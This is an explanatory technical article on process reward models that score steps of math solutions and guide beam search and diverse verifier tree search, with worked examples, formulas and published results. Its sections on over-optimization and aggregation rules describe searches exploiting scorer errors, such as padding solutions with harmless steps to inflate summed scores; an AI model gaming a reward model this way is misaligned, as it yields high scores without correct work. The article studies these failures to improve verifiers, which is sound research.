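# Process reward models as guides for step-level search, and how search exploits their errors

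## What a step score is and how it steers a search

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores the intermediate steps of a written solution. Researchers developed PRMs for language models that solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning, and at first used the scores to choose among complete solutions. Later work applied the scores to unfinished solutions. A search procedure generates several possible next steps, scores each with the PRM, extends the best and drops the rest. The scores then determine which solutions get written, so the PRM's mistakes do more harm. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems and from open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it may not carry over to other tasks or to much larger models.

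### A scored solution

Qwen, the language-model team at Alibaba, uses a word problem as an example in its documentation for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On Friday, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on Sue's lawn. On Saturday, they take a third of them, paint them white and put them back. On Sunday, they add 18 more pink ones. How many more pink flamingos than white ones are there? The answer is 24, since 12 + 18 = 30 are pink and 6 are white.

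The solution supplied with the problem arrives at 30. Qwen also publishes scores for this solution from an older baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, and the PURE project ran the same text through its own PRM. The table gives each score as the probability that the step is correct. PURE's original scores range from −1 to 1 and are rescaled to match.

| Step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PURE's PRM |
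|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friday: 18 pink | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2. Saturday: 12 pink and 6 white, "thus" 18 pink and 6 white | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 3. Sunday: 18 + 18 = 36 pink, 6 white | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 4. 36 − 6 = 30, so the answer is 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

The mistake is in step 2, which counts the white flamingos as pink. Both Qwen models mark that step down sharply. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gives a perfect score to step 4, which states a wrong answer. A program that ranked solutions by their latest score would put this one at the top.

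The training data probably explains part of this. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the paper behind Qwen's PRMs, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe removing every step after the first wrong one because they considered the later steps' validity irrelevant. A model trained this way gets no examples of correct arithmetic built on an earlier mistake, like that in steps 3 and 4.

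PURE's PRM fails differently, by marking the faulty step itself as correct. Its original score for step 2 is 0.19, which matches Qwen's to two decimals, but PURE treats any score above 0 as correct. Anyone who switches PRMs and keeps the old threshold can reverse the verdicts without noticing.

### The parts of a search

The *policy model* is the language model that proposes the steps. A *step* is a unit of written reasoning that the PRM scores as a whole, usually a paragraph that ends in a line break. A *partial solution* is the problem together with the steps written so far. Qwen's software scores a step by placing a marker after it and reading the probability that the PRM classifies the marker as positive. These PRMs process text from left to right, so the score at step 2 depends only on the problem and the first two steps. A search can therefore use a PRM to score incomplete solutions.

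An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores complete solutions, and its training labels record only whether the final answer was right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) puts the difference compactly. An ORM takes a problem $q$ and a whole solution $x$ and returns one probability, $p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x)$. A PRM returns one for every step $x_t$, given the problem and the steps before it:

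$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

An ORM would give the flamingo solution a single score, while a PRM gives it four, one for each step. Because the PRM scores each step in context, each score can also be read as a score for the partial solution that ends at that step.

To guide a search, a step score should indicate whether a partial solution can still lead to the correct answer. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) calls a partial solution *viable* if some complete solution with the correct answer begins with it. Taken literally, this includes almost any text, because a solution can always declare its earlier steps mistaken and start over. A more useful definition is that the policy model being used can still reach the correct answer. Viability in this sense differs from correctness. A policy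 model might recover from the slip in step 2 if it rereads its work, but not otherwise, and a weak policy model can get stuck even after steps that are all correct. PRMs differ in which of the two properties their training labels capture.

### From checking finished solutions to steering unfinished ones

Outcome scoring came before step scoring. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained what is now called an outcome reward model (ORM), using GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems released with the paper. They used the ORM for *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N complete solutions independently and keeps the one with the highest score. With 100 solutions per test problem, this improved on fine-tuning alone by about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

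A correct answer can rest on bad reasoning, though, and a label on the answer alone will not reveal it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K at DeepMind. Their annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Everything before it counted as correct, everything from there on as incorrect. (Under that convention steps 3 and 4 of the flamingo solution should both score near zero.)

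The policy model had 70 billion parameters and produced 96 solutions per problem. Majority voting gave wrong final answers to 22.3% of problems. Weighting the votes by ORM score cut this to 14.8%, and weighting them by PRM score cut it to 14.1%. Among selected solutions with correct final answers, 4.4% contained a wrong step with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a gap well within the annotators' disagreement.

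So the step labels helped very little here. One reason may be that the PRM was trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions, starting from the ORM's parameters. Another is that the ORM had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warned that this could be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to correct answers.

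Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) got a much clearer result in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with far more labels and problems considerably harder than GSM8K's. They fine-tuned their models from GPT-4, collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps (the PRM800K dataset), and tested on 500 problems from MATH. They scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities. Selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked one with the correct answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both the ORM and majority voting at every number of solutions tested, and its lead widened as that number grew.

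That comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, labeled by their large PRM. Models trained on step labels still did better at every quantity of data. The researchers attribute the earlier near-tie to scale, since a few step labels work about as well as many answer labels.

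Even this PRM let wrong steps through. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. The solution counts five favourable cases out of 30, one per colour, and answers 1/6. But Bob holds two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten favourable cases and the answer is 1/3. The sentence with the error reads naturally, and the PRM accepted it.

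All the accuracy figures so far come from *reranking*, where the policy model finishes every solution before any score has an effect. Uesato and colleagues also tried *steering*, where the search selects a candidate after each step. In early experiments steering raised the final-answer error by 1–2%, and they stopped using it at test time. They still used it to generate training data, sampling 96 candidate steps, continuing from the one with the highest PRM score, and repeating this for up to 15 steps.

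Steering became popular once researchers began to describe reasoning as a search problem. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) treats partial solutions as the nodes of a tree and uses a language model's evaluations of them as a *heuristic*, an estimate that guides which nodes to explore next. A route planner uses a heuristic when it explores roads in order of their straight-line distance to the destination. That distance is not the travel time, but it is quick to compute and usually leads in the right direction. A PRM can also serve as a heuristic, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces how PRMs went from rerankers to components of search algorithms.

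*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) separates the evaluation of partial solutions from the goal test, which checks whether a solution has succeeded. A route planner can check whether it has reached the destination, but a program working on a mathematics problem without an answer key can detect only that a solution has ended, not that it is right. In practice, the same PRM often has to both guide the search and choose among the results, so an error that misdirected the search can also determine which solution is chosen.

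The simplest such search is step-level beam search. With a *beam width* of 4, it keeps four partial solutions at a time. The policy model writes four next steps for each, the PRM scores the 16 results (the *candidate pool*), and the search keeps the best four and repeats. With a beam width of 1, the search is greedy and follows a single path. With a width of 16 and one continuation each, it discards nothing until the end, which makes it best-of-N. Reranking and steering are in this sense two settings of one procedure, and the beam width determines how much the search depends on scores for partial solutions.

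### Why an error costs more during the search

An example with invented numbers illustrates the case for steering. Suppose every solution takes ten steps, a single unsound step ruins it, and the compute budget allows 40 steps in total. Reranking generates four complete solutions, while greedy steering generates four candidates for each of the ten steps. Suppose also that when at least one option is sound, the scorer still picks an unsound one 3% of the time, independently at each selection.

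| Chance that the policy model writes a sound step | Steering, perfect scorer | Steering, 3% misses | Reranking, perfect scorer | Reranking, 3% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 39% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 95% | over 99% | 74% | 97% | 94% |

With the weak policy model, steering does about a hundred times better than reranking, because four complete attempts almost never include a sound one. With the strong policy model, steering would do slightly better if the scorer made no errors, but the same small error rate puts it 20 points behind. Reranking relies on the scorer for one selection, while steering relies on it for ten, so errors have more chances to accumulate. The exact figures mean little, because real scoring errors are not independent and real policy models sometimes recover from a bad step, but errors still compound in real searches.

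Scores that are too low and scores that are too high do different damage. In reranking, a score that is too low rejects one finished solution. Any other correct solutions remain, and the rejected one is still available for a vote or for rescoring with a better model. In beam search, a score that is too low removes a viable partial solution and everything that would have been generated from it. If it was the only viable one in the pool, the search can succeed only if the policy model repairs a bad path, and later scores, however accurate, can't bring the lost one back. A score that is too high wastes computation on a bad partial solution. At a beam width of 4, one such partial solution takes up a quarter of the next round's generation, and if its continuations also score well, they can crowd out the rest. Joo and Klabjan add that the search determines which texts the PRM scores, so the PRM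 may have to score partial solutions unlike any in its training data.

More searching does not correct for errors in the step scores, and it can make the results worse. *Over-optimization* means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A greedy search picks a non-viable candidate whenever at least one outscores every viable candidate. Adding non-viable candidates makes this more likely and adding viable ones makes it less likely, so the outcome depends on the mix of candidates as well as the size of the errors.

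Over-optimization predates PRMs. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, and they suspected that the larger samples contained solutions that fooled the verifier. Lightman and colleagues saw a similar slight decline with their ORM on the easiest fifth of their problems, but not with their PRM on the same solutions. How soon over-optimization sets in evidently depends a good deal on the verifier. Both results concern reranking. For guided search, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an early lead over independent sampling shrinks as the number of samples grows, and that the problem is worse on difficult questions, where people most want search to help.

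## Choosing what the step score measures

Whether a step score is wrong depends on what it should measure. A PRM that measures correctness should score step 2 of the flamingo solution near 0, while one that predicts success should give it the remaining chance of reaching the correct answer. The two kinds of score lead a search to keep different partial solutions, even when both are accurate.

### Correctness, value and progress

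Let $q$ be the problem and $x_t$ the step at position $t$. *Correctness* concerns the step itself, given what comes before it:

$$C_t = \Pr(x_t \text{ is correct} \mid q, x_{1:t-1})$$

A *value* is the probability that the policy model $\pi$ reaches the correct answer if it writes the rest of the solution:

$$V^{\pi}_t = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid q, x_{1:t},\ \pi \text{ continues})$$

*Progress* is the change in value that the step causes. Researchers in reinforcement learning call it the advantage:

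$$A^{\mu}_t = V^{\mu}_t - V^{\mu}_{t-1}$$

The formula for progress uses $\mu$ instead of $\pi$ because one model can write the steps while another finishes the solution to measure the chance of success. Correctness depends on neither model, but value and progress change with the model that finishes the solution, even if the text stays the same.

Suppose the policy model has written Friday's step of the flamingo problem and would reach the correct answer from there 60% of the time. The table compares three candidates for the next step, using invented scores.

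| Candidate step | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the pink flamingos minus the white ones." | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "A third of 18 is 6, so 12 are pink and 6 are white." | 1.00 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| "12 pink and 6 white, thus 18 pink and 6 white." | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

The restatement of the question is correct but useless. It scores as high on correctness as the real calculation, so a search that ranks by correctness could restate the problem until it runs out of steps. Its value is 60%, the same as before the step. That is lower than the calculation's value, but it could be higher than the value of a good step in another partial solution that started from a worse position. Of the three measures, only progress, which is zero here, shows that the step did nothing.

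One remedy is to change what counts as correct. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model label their training steps, and included the label "unnecessary" for steps that are valid but don't help solve the problem.

### Measuring progress with a second model

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a search should reward progress, the change in the chance of success after a step, as well as value, the chance itself. In the paper's example, a beam of width 2 holds one partial solution with a 60% chance of success and another with 30%. The policy model writes three steps for each. The steps from the 60% solution lead to 70%, 55% and 50%, and those from the 30% solution lead to 50%, 35% and 25%. Ranking by value keeps the 70% and 55% candidates, which both come from the 60% solution,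 even though the step to 55% lowered the chance of success. Ranking by progress keeps the step from 60% to 70% and the step from 30% to 50%.

The example does not settle whether progress is the better score. If the values are exact and the policy model finishes both solutions without further search, keeping the 70% and 55% solutions gives at least one correct answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 85% for keeping the 70% and 50% solutions. Scoring progress can help when the search still has selections to make, or when the values are only estimates. If the PRM has overrated the 60% solution, all its descendants may share the error, so a beam with two parents is safer.

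In practice Setlur and colleagues combine the two. They train *process advantage verifiers* (PAVs), models that predict progress, and rank candidates by

$$V^{\pi}_t + \alpha A^{\mu}_t$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. In the example, if the same model measures both terms, any $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 2 keeps the 70% candidate first and puts the step from 30% to 50% second.

The harder choice is $\mu$, which Setlur and colleagues call the *prover*. For example, one candidate step for solving $4x + 3y = 25$ and $7x + 6y = 49$ doubles the first equation and subtracts the second, which gives $x = 1$. Another is the false equation $10x + 9y = 25$. A very capable prover solves the problem after either step, because it discards the false equation and starts again, so both steps show zero progress. A very weak prover fails after either step, so both again show zero progress. A useful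 prover succeeds after the good step and fails after the bad one.

One way to get such a prover is to give the policy model several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, best-of-$K$ with a perfect selector succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - p)^K$. If a step raises $p$ from 0.10 to 0.30, progress under the policy model alone is 0.20. With $K = 4$, the success probability rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so progress is 0.42. With $K = 32$, it rises from 0.97 to nearly 1, so progress is only 0.03. In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter policy model, Setlur and colleagues found that $K = 4$ worked better than 2 or 32. For their 27-billion-parameter policy model, a prover based on a 9-billion-parameter model worked better than one based on the policy model itself.

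They also prove a result for reinforcement learning, where the scores train the policy model. Up to constants, the improvement from one update is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{x \sim \pi}\, A^{\mu}(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\mu}(x)\, A^{\pi}(x)\big]$$

The variance is large when the prover distinguishes between the policy model's candidate steps. The product is negative when the prover favours steps from which the policy model does badly. This explains how a prover weaker than the policy model can still help. The proof assumes exact values and doesn't cover beam search.

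Setlur and colleagues tested PAVs in search using Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH problems. Beam search with PAVs was 8–10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. They also report that it was about eight times more compute-efficient than beam search on value alone, a comparison that isolates the effect of the target. The drawback is that PAVs require estimating a second quantity, with its own prover and training data.

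### Where the labels come from

Human annotators can label each step's correctness directly, as they did for Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset. *SCAN* (2025), a paper about cleaning up automatic labels, describes manual annotation as the primary but very costly source of step labels.

The usual substitute for human labels is *Monte Carlo estimation*, which estimates a probability by repeated sampling. In Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024), a language model continues the solution several times from each step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. If $M$ of $N$ continuations are right, the step's *soft label* is $M/N$. Its *hard label* is 1 if any continuation is right and 0 otherwise. No one has to read the steps, but a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations.

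The faulty flamingo step, which gives the number of pink ones as both 12 and 18, shows how a wrong step can get a good label. Suppose the model continues from it eight times. Six continuations take the 18, add 18 more and answer 30. One notices the contradiction, corrects it and reaches the right answer, 24. One ignores the second half of the sentence, takes the 12 and also answers 24. The soft label is 2/8, or 0.25, and the hard label is 1, the same as for a flawless step. If the true chance of recovery from a wrong step is 25%, the step will get a hard label of 1 about 90% of the time, because it gets a 0 only when all eight continuations fail.

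Conversely, correct steps on hard problems can be scored as wrong. If the model can finish the problem only 10% of the time after a correct step, all eight continuations fail in 43% of cases and the step gets a 0. *SCAN* reports that annotating models underestimate the correctness of some steps and overestimate that of others. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, attribute the problem to Monte Carlo labels depending on which model continues from a step, which should not affect whether the step is correct.

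All of this counts as noise only if the score is meant to measure correctness. As an estimate of value, 0.25 for the faulty step may be exactly right, and the only source of error is the small sample. With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18, so two steps of equal value can easily get labels of 0.4 and 0.6. If the values are for a particular search, the continuations also have to come from the policy model that the search will use, or one of similar strength.

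A language model can also act as judge. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each problem with its solution and told it to check the paragraphs in order, write out an analysis of each, and stop at the first error. The labels measure correctness, like human ones, and they are only as good as the judge's mathematics. As *SCAN* points out, this amounts to distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller PRM. (A judge that writes out its checks can also score steps during the search itself, as a generative verifier.)

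### How much the labels matter

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from each source. They tested them with best-of-8 on seven sets of problems, scoring each solution by the product of its step scores. They also tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark on which a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM can't do well by approving everything.

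| Source of labels | Labeled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they share the same problems and solutions. There, the judge's labels beat Monte Carlo labels by 6.4 points at finding errors. The human labels did even better with less than a third of the data, but they belong to different solutions, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the annotators.

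Much of the damage from Monte Carlo labels came from the PRM rejecting correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels recognised only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions as correct, against 95.4% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. That fits the pattern of good steps on hard problems being labelled zero because no continuation succeeds. In a beam search, such a PRM would tend to discard viable partial solutions on hard problems, where they are scarce.

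Best-of-8 reverses the ranking of Qwen's Monte Carlo labels and the human labels, and none of the four PRMs matched majority voting's 66.2%. Best-of-8 gives full credit for a right answer even when the reasoning is faulty. Annotators found process errors in 5.1% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's correct-answer solutions on GSM8K and 43.4% of those on Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly rejects these solutions loses accuracy on best-of-8. ProcessBench has the opposite bias, because it tests correctness and so puts a good value model at a disadvantage. Neither test measures how well a score guides a search.

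Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the position of the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a PRM trained on them scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, almost the same as one trained on all 860,000 with the judge's labels. On a larger set of 3 million solutions, hard and soft labels both gave an F1 of 40.2 before filtering. After the filter cut the set to 1.5 million, hard labels gave 66.5 and soft labels only 49.3. A soft label of 0.5 on a correct step trains a correctness scorer to rate the step as half wrong.

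They also tried stricter thresholds for the hard label. Accepting a step if any of its eight continuations succeeds worked best, and requiring all eight to succeed cut the F1 from 40.2 to 29.5. The lenient rule accepts more wrong steps, as the flamingo example shows, but the strict rule evidently rejects an even larger number of correct ones.

### Combining correctness with value

The two targets also fail at different points in a solution. Chen and colleagues tested a correctness scorer and a value scorer on PRMBench, another benchmark of step errors. The correctness scorer was better at detecting errors early in a solution and weakened later, while the value scorer was inaccurate early and improved later. A plausible reason is that an early value has to summarise many possible continuations, while checking a late step can require keeping track of everything before it.

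Their model, BiRM, therefore makes both predictions, from two small output layers on one language model. It ranks partial solutions by

$$f(x_{1:t}) = g(x_{1:t}) + \beta\, h(x_{1:t})$$

where $g$ combines the correctness scores so far, $h$ is the estimated value and $\beta$ is a weight. The idea comes from A*, a classic path-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the route so far to an estimate of the cost that remains. The analogy is loose, because A* adds two quantities in the same unit, such as kilometres, while $g$ and $h$ are different kinds of score and $\beta$ has to set the exchange rate.

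On MATH-500, with 100 candidates per round and a policy model based on Qwen2.5-7B, beam search solved 62.5% of problems with BiRM, 60.7% with a correctness PRM and 60.1% with an ORM. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 46.1%, 42.3% and 41.1%. Each figure is for the method's best beam width. Chen and colleagues also set $\beta$ separately for each policy model and test set, at values from 1.0 to 3.5, so someone with a new task would need labeled problems to tune it and might gain less.

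They also compared ways to label the value. With best-of-512 on MATH-500 and the Qwen2.5-7B model, soft labels gave 63.4% and hard labels 62.8%. The method that needs the least compute, which copies the final answer's label onto every step and uses no continuations, gave 61.1%. A model trained only on such labels is called an *outcome-supervised value model*, or OVM. Soft labels were slightly ahead here but well behind in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because a fraction is a natural label for a probability of success but a poor one for a yes-or-no property of a step.

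Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, connect correctness to the outcome without a second score. Their *conditional reward modeling* defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. The model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. (This $h$ has nothing to do with BiRM's.) The probability that the solution is still sound after step $t$ is then a product:

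$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(k)\big)$$

At the last step $T$, $S(T)$ is the predicted probability of a correct answer. Each step's reward is the term it adds to $\log S(T)$, $r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$.

The training loss enforces the link. For a solution with a correct answer, the loss is $-\log S(T)$. For a solution that fails, with its first wrong state at step $z$, the loss has two terms. The first, $-\log(1 - S(T))$, lowers the whole solution's score. The second, $-\log\big[h(z)\prod_{k<z}(1 - h(k))\big]$, raises $h$ at step $z$ and lowers it at the steps before.

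If such a model gave the four flamingo steps $h$ values of 0.02, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.02, then $S$ would be 0.98, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. $S$ can never rise, so the harmless arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 doesn't restore it, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave the last step a perfect score. This is a drawback when the policy model makes a slip and then repairs it. Such a slip isn't a wrong state by this definition, but if the scoring model has already scored it as one, the repair can't bring $S$ back up.

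All the reward models were trained on the same Math-Shepherd data. Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 candidates per round, beam search with conditional rewards solved 64.1% of MATH500 problems, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary PRM and 61.1% for the best alternative. With Llama3.1-8B, the method solved 41.0% and the best alternative 41.3%, so the advantage depends on the policy model.

### From step scores to a solution score

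An *aggregation rule* turns the step scores into one number for the whole solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares six rules for best-of-8 on 23 sets of problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. The table gives each rule's accuracy alongside an example of two solutions. The wrong one is the flamingo solution, which the same PRM scored 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00. The right one is invented and has three steps, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92.

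| Rule | Best-of-8 accuracy | Score of the wrong solution | Score of the right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 72.7% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 72.2% | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Average | 72.1% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Product | 72.0% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Maximum | 68.8% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 67.6% | 3.17 | 2.77 |

The sum picks the wrong solution because it has four steps, while the right solution has three and could score at most 3.00. Any further step with a positive score raises the sum, so this rule rewards padding. The maximum is high if a single step scores well, and the flamingo solution had such a step as soon as it copied the number 18 from the problem. Both rules did worse than majority voting, at 71.4%, and significantly worse than the last score.

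Padding can also fool the average, but it takes more added steps. Seven restatements of the question, each with a score of 1.00, would lift the wrong solution's average just above the right one's. The product instead favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and twenty to 0.36. With the minimum, extra good steps don't lower a solution's score, but one unfairly low step score is enough to give a correct solution a low score, and this is more likely in longer solutions.

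The last score had the highest accuracy of the six, even though it fails on the flamingo example. This can happen because the last step usually contains the answer, and Cinquin and colleagues found that scores near the end of a solution correlate best with whether the answer is right (about 0.5, against 0.37 ten steps earlier). The last score's lead over the minimum, average and product was not statistically significant.

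Which rule makes sense depends on the target. Multiplying is legitimate when each number is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, as in conditional reward modeling. Values don't multiply. A solution that goes well might have values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and their product of about 0.32 penalises it for having once been uncertain, when the last value already takes the whole solution into account. Progress, on the other hand, can safely be summed, because the intermediate values cancel:

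$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}_t = V^{\mu}_T - V^{\mu}_0$$

A restatement adds zero to this sum, so the problem with the sum in Cinquin and colleagues' test was that it added scores that are never negative.

Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence in their best-of-8 tests. For the PRM trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo-labeled solutions, the last score gave 66.7%, the product 65.9% and the minimum 64.1%. The order reversed for the PRM trained on human labels, with 65.6% for the minimum, 64.9% for the product and 64.7% for the last score. Using the minimum instead of the last score lowered the Monte Carlo PRM's result by 2.6 points, more than the gap between the best and worst label sources in their earlier comparison.

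Even the minimum step score may not reflect the reasoning. In four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so the minimum often reflected only the answer. During a search, there is no answer yet to judge. A value PRM can rank partial solutions by their latest score, since that score already accounts for earlier mistakes. A correctness PRM's latest score may no longer reflect those mistakes, as the flamingo scores show, which is a reason to use the minimum or product of all the step scores so far.

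## Running the search

Once each partial solution has a score, the search algorithm decides which ones to compare with each other and how many next steps to generate from each one it keeps. All the common algorithms combine a policy model with a PRM, so switching between them mostly means changing these rules, but that alone can change the answer.

Three numbers describe most of these searches. The beam width $B$ is the number of partial solutions kept at each step, $M$ is the number of next steps the policy model writes for each one, and $N = B \times M$ is the size of the candidate pool. Papers differ in which number they call the beam width. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for $M$, so its search with a "beam width of 4" and 256 candidates keeps 64 partial solutions. Cinquin and colleagues also report a beam of 4, but their search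 keeps four partial solutions and generates six next steps for each.

$N$ is also the usual measure of the budget. Writing $N$ candidates at each of $T$ steps produces about as much text as writing $N$ independent solutions of $T$ steps.

### Beam search

Snell and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, run step-level beam search like this:

1. Write $N$ first steps for the problem.
2. Score every candidate with the PRM.
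3. Keep the $B$ candidates with the highest scores and delete the rest.
4. Write $M$ next steps for each one kept, which brings the pool back to $N$.
5. Repeat from 2 until the solutions are complete or the search reaches its limit on rounds.
6. Choose an answer from the completed solutions.

For solutions of ten steps and a pool of 16, the policy model writes 160 steps and the PRM gives 160 scores. The scores affect the search only at point 3 of each round, and nothing deleted there can return.

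Deleting paths can do harm even when the scores contain no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a problem with $H$ steps on which beam search, at any width up to $2^{H/2-1}$ (512 for 20 steps), has deleted every path with a particular first step by the halfway point, and returns a worse result than it could have. The scores are exact values, but of a kind suited to random sampling. Beam search would succeed with ordinary exact values.

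In Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024), Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush tried to reproduce Snell and colleagues' results with models that anyone can download. They used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as the policy model and took problems from MATH-500. Beam search with a budget of 4 was as accurate as best-of-16, and with a budget of 16 it matched best-of-256. With a budget of 32, it matched the single-attempt accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model eight times the size. If $M$ is 4, as in one of Snell and colleagues' settings, a budget of 4 keeps only one partial solution, so even a greedy search can do well with a weak policy model.

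These savings are measured only in text generated by the policy model and leave out the computation used to run the PRM. On the easier problems, however, beam search with a large budget did worse than best-of-N and sometimes worse than majority voting. In the search trees, one high-scoring step could make the whole tree collapse onto a single path.

If the PRM overrates one partial solution and all its descendants, they can quickly fill the beam. With $B = 4$ and $M = 4$, the solution's four continuations fill it in one round. With $B = 64$ and the same $M$, this takes three rounds, as the descendants grow from 4 to 16 to 64. The search then still generates 256 candidates a round, but they all share the same early steps. If one of those steps is wrong, all the candidates are wrong too unless the policy model corrects the error.

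### Diverse verifier tree search

Hugging Face's remedy was *diverse verifier tree search* (DVTS), which splits the budget into separate searches:

1. Divide the budget into $N/M$ independent subtrees.
2. In each subtree, write $M$ first steps and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Write $M$ next steps from it and again keep only the best.
4. Repeat 3 until the solution is complete or the subtree reaches the depth limit.
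5. Choose an answer from the completed solutions, one per subtree.

The policy model writes, and the PRM scores, as many steps as in beam search. But the search now compares each step's score only with others in the same subtree, so an overrated step can displace the alternatives in only one subtree. The search still can't return to a path it has dropped.

The example below uses invented scores and runs both searches on three-step solutions, with eight candidates per round and a beam width of two. Both searches generate four next steps for each partial solution they keep. In DVTS, candidates A to D belong to the first subtree and E to H to the second.

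| Round | Extended from | Candidates and scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the problem | A 0.90, B 0.85, C 0.60, D 0.40 |
| 1 | the problem | E 0.75, F 0.70, G 0.55, H 0.30 |
| 2 | A | A1 0.88, A2 0.84, A3 0.70, A4 0.55 |
| 2 | B | B1 0.80, B2 0.78, B3 0.66, B4 0.50 |
| 2 | E | E1 0.82, E2 0.74, E3 0.61, E4 0.45 |
| 3 | A1 | A1a 0.72, A1b 0.70, A1c 0.65, A1d 0.50 |
| 3 | A2 | A2a 0.76, A2b 0.69, A2c 0.60, A2d 0.48 |
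| 3 | E1 | E1a 0.93, E1b 0.80, E1c 0.71, E1d 0.52 |

In round 1, beam search keeps the two best of all eight candidates, while DVTS keeps the best one from each group of four. After that, the two methods choose from different candidates.

| Round | Beam search keeps | DVTS keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.90), B (0.85) | A (0.90), E (0.75) |
| 2 | A1 (0.88), A2 (0.84) | A1 (0.88), E1 (0.82) |
| 3 | A2a (0.76), A1a (0.72) | E1a (0.93), A1a (0.72) |

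By round 2, beam search keeps only paths that descend from A. It returns A2a, which scores 0.76. It never generates E1a, which DVTS finds, because it dropped E in the first round for scoring 0.10 less than B.

The protection also limits DVTS, which had to drop A2 in round 2 even though A2 scored higher than E1. DVTS would have kept extending E even if all of E's continuations had scored 0.20, whereas beam search would have moved that half of the budget elsewhere.

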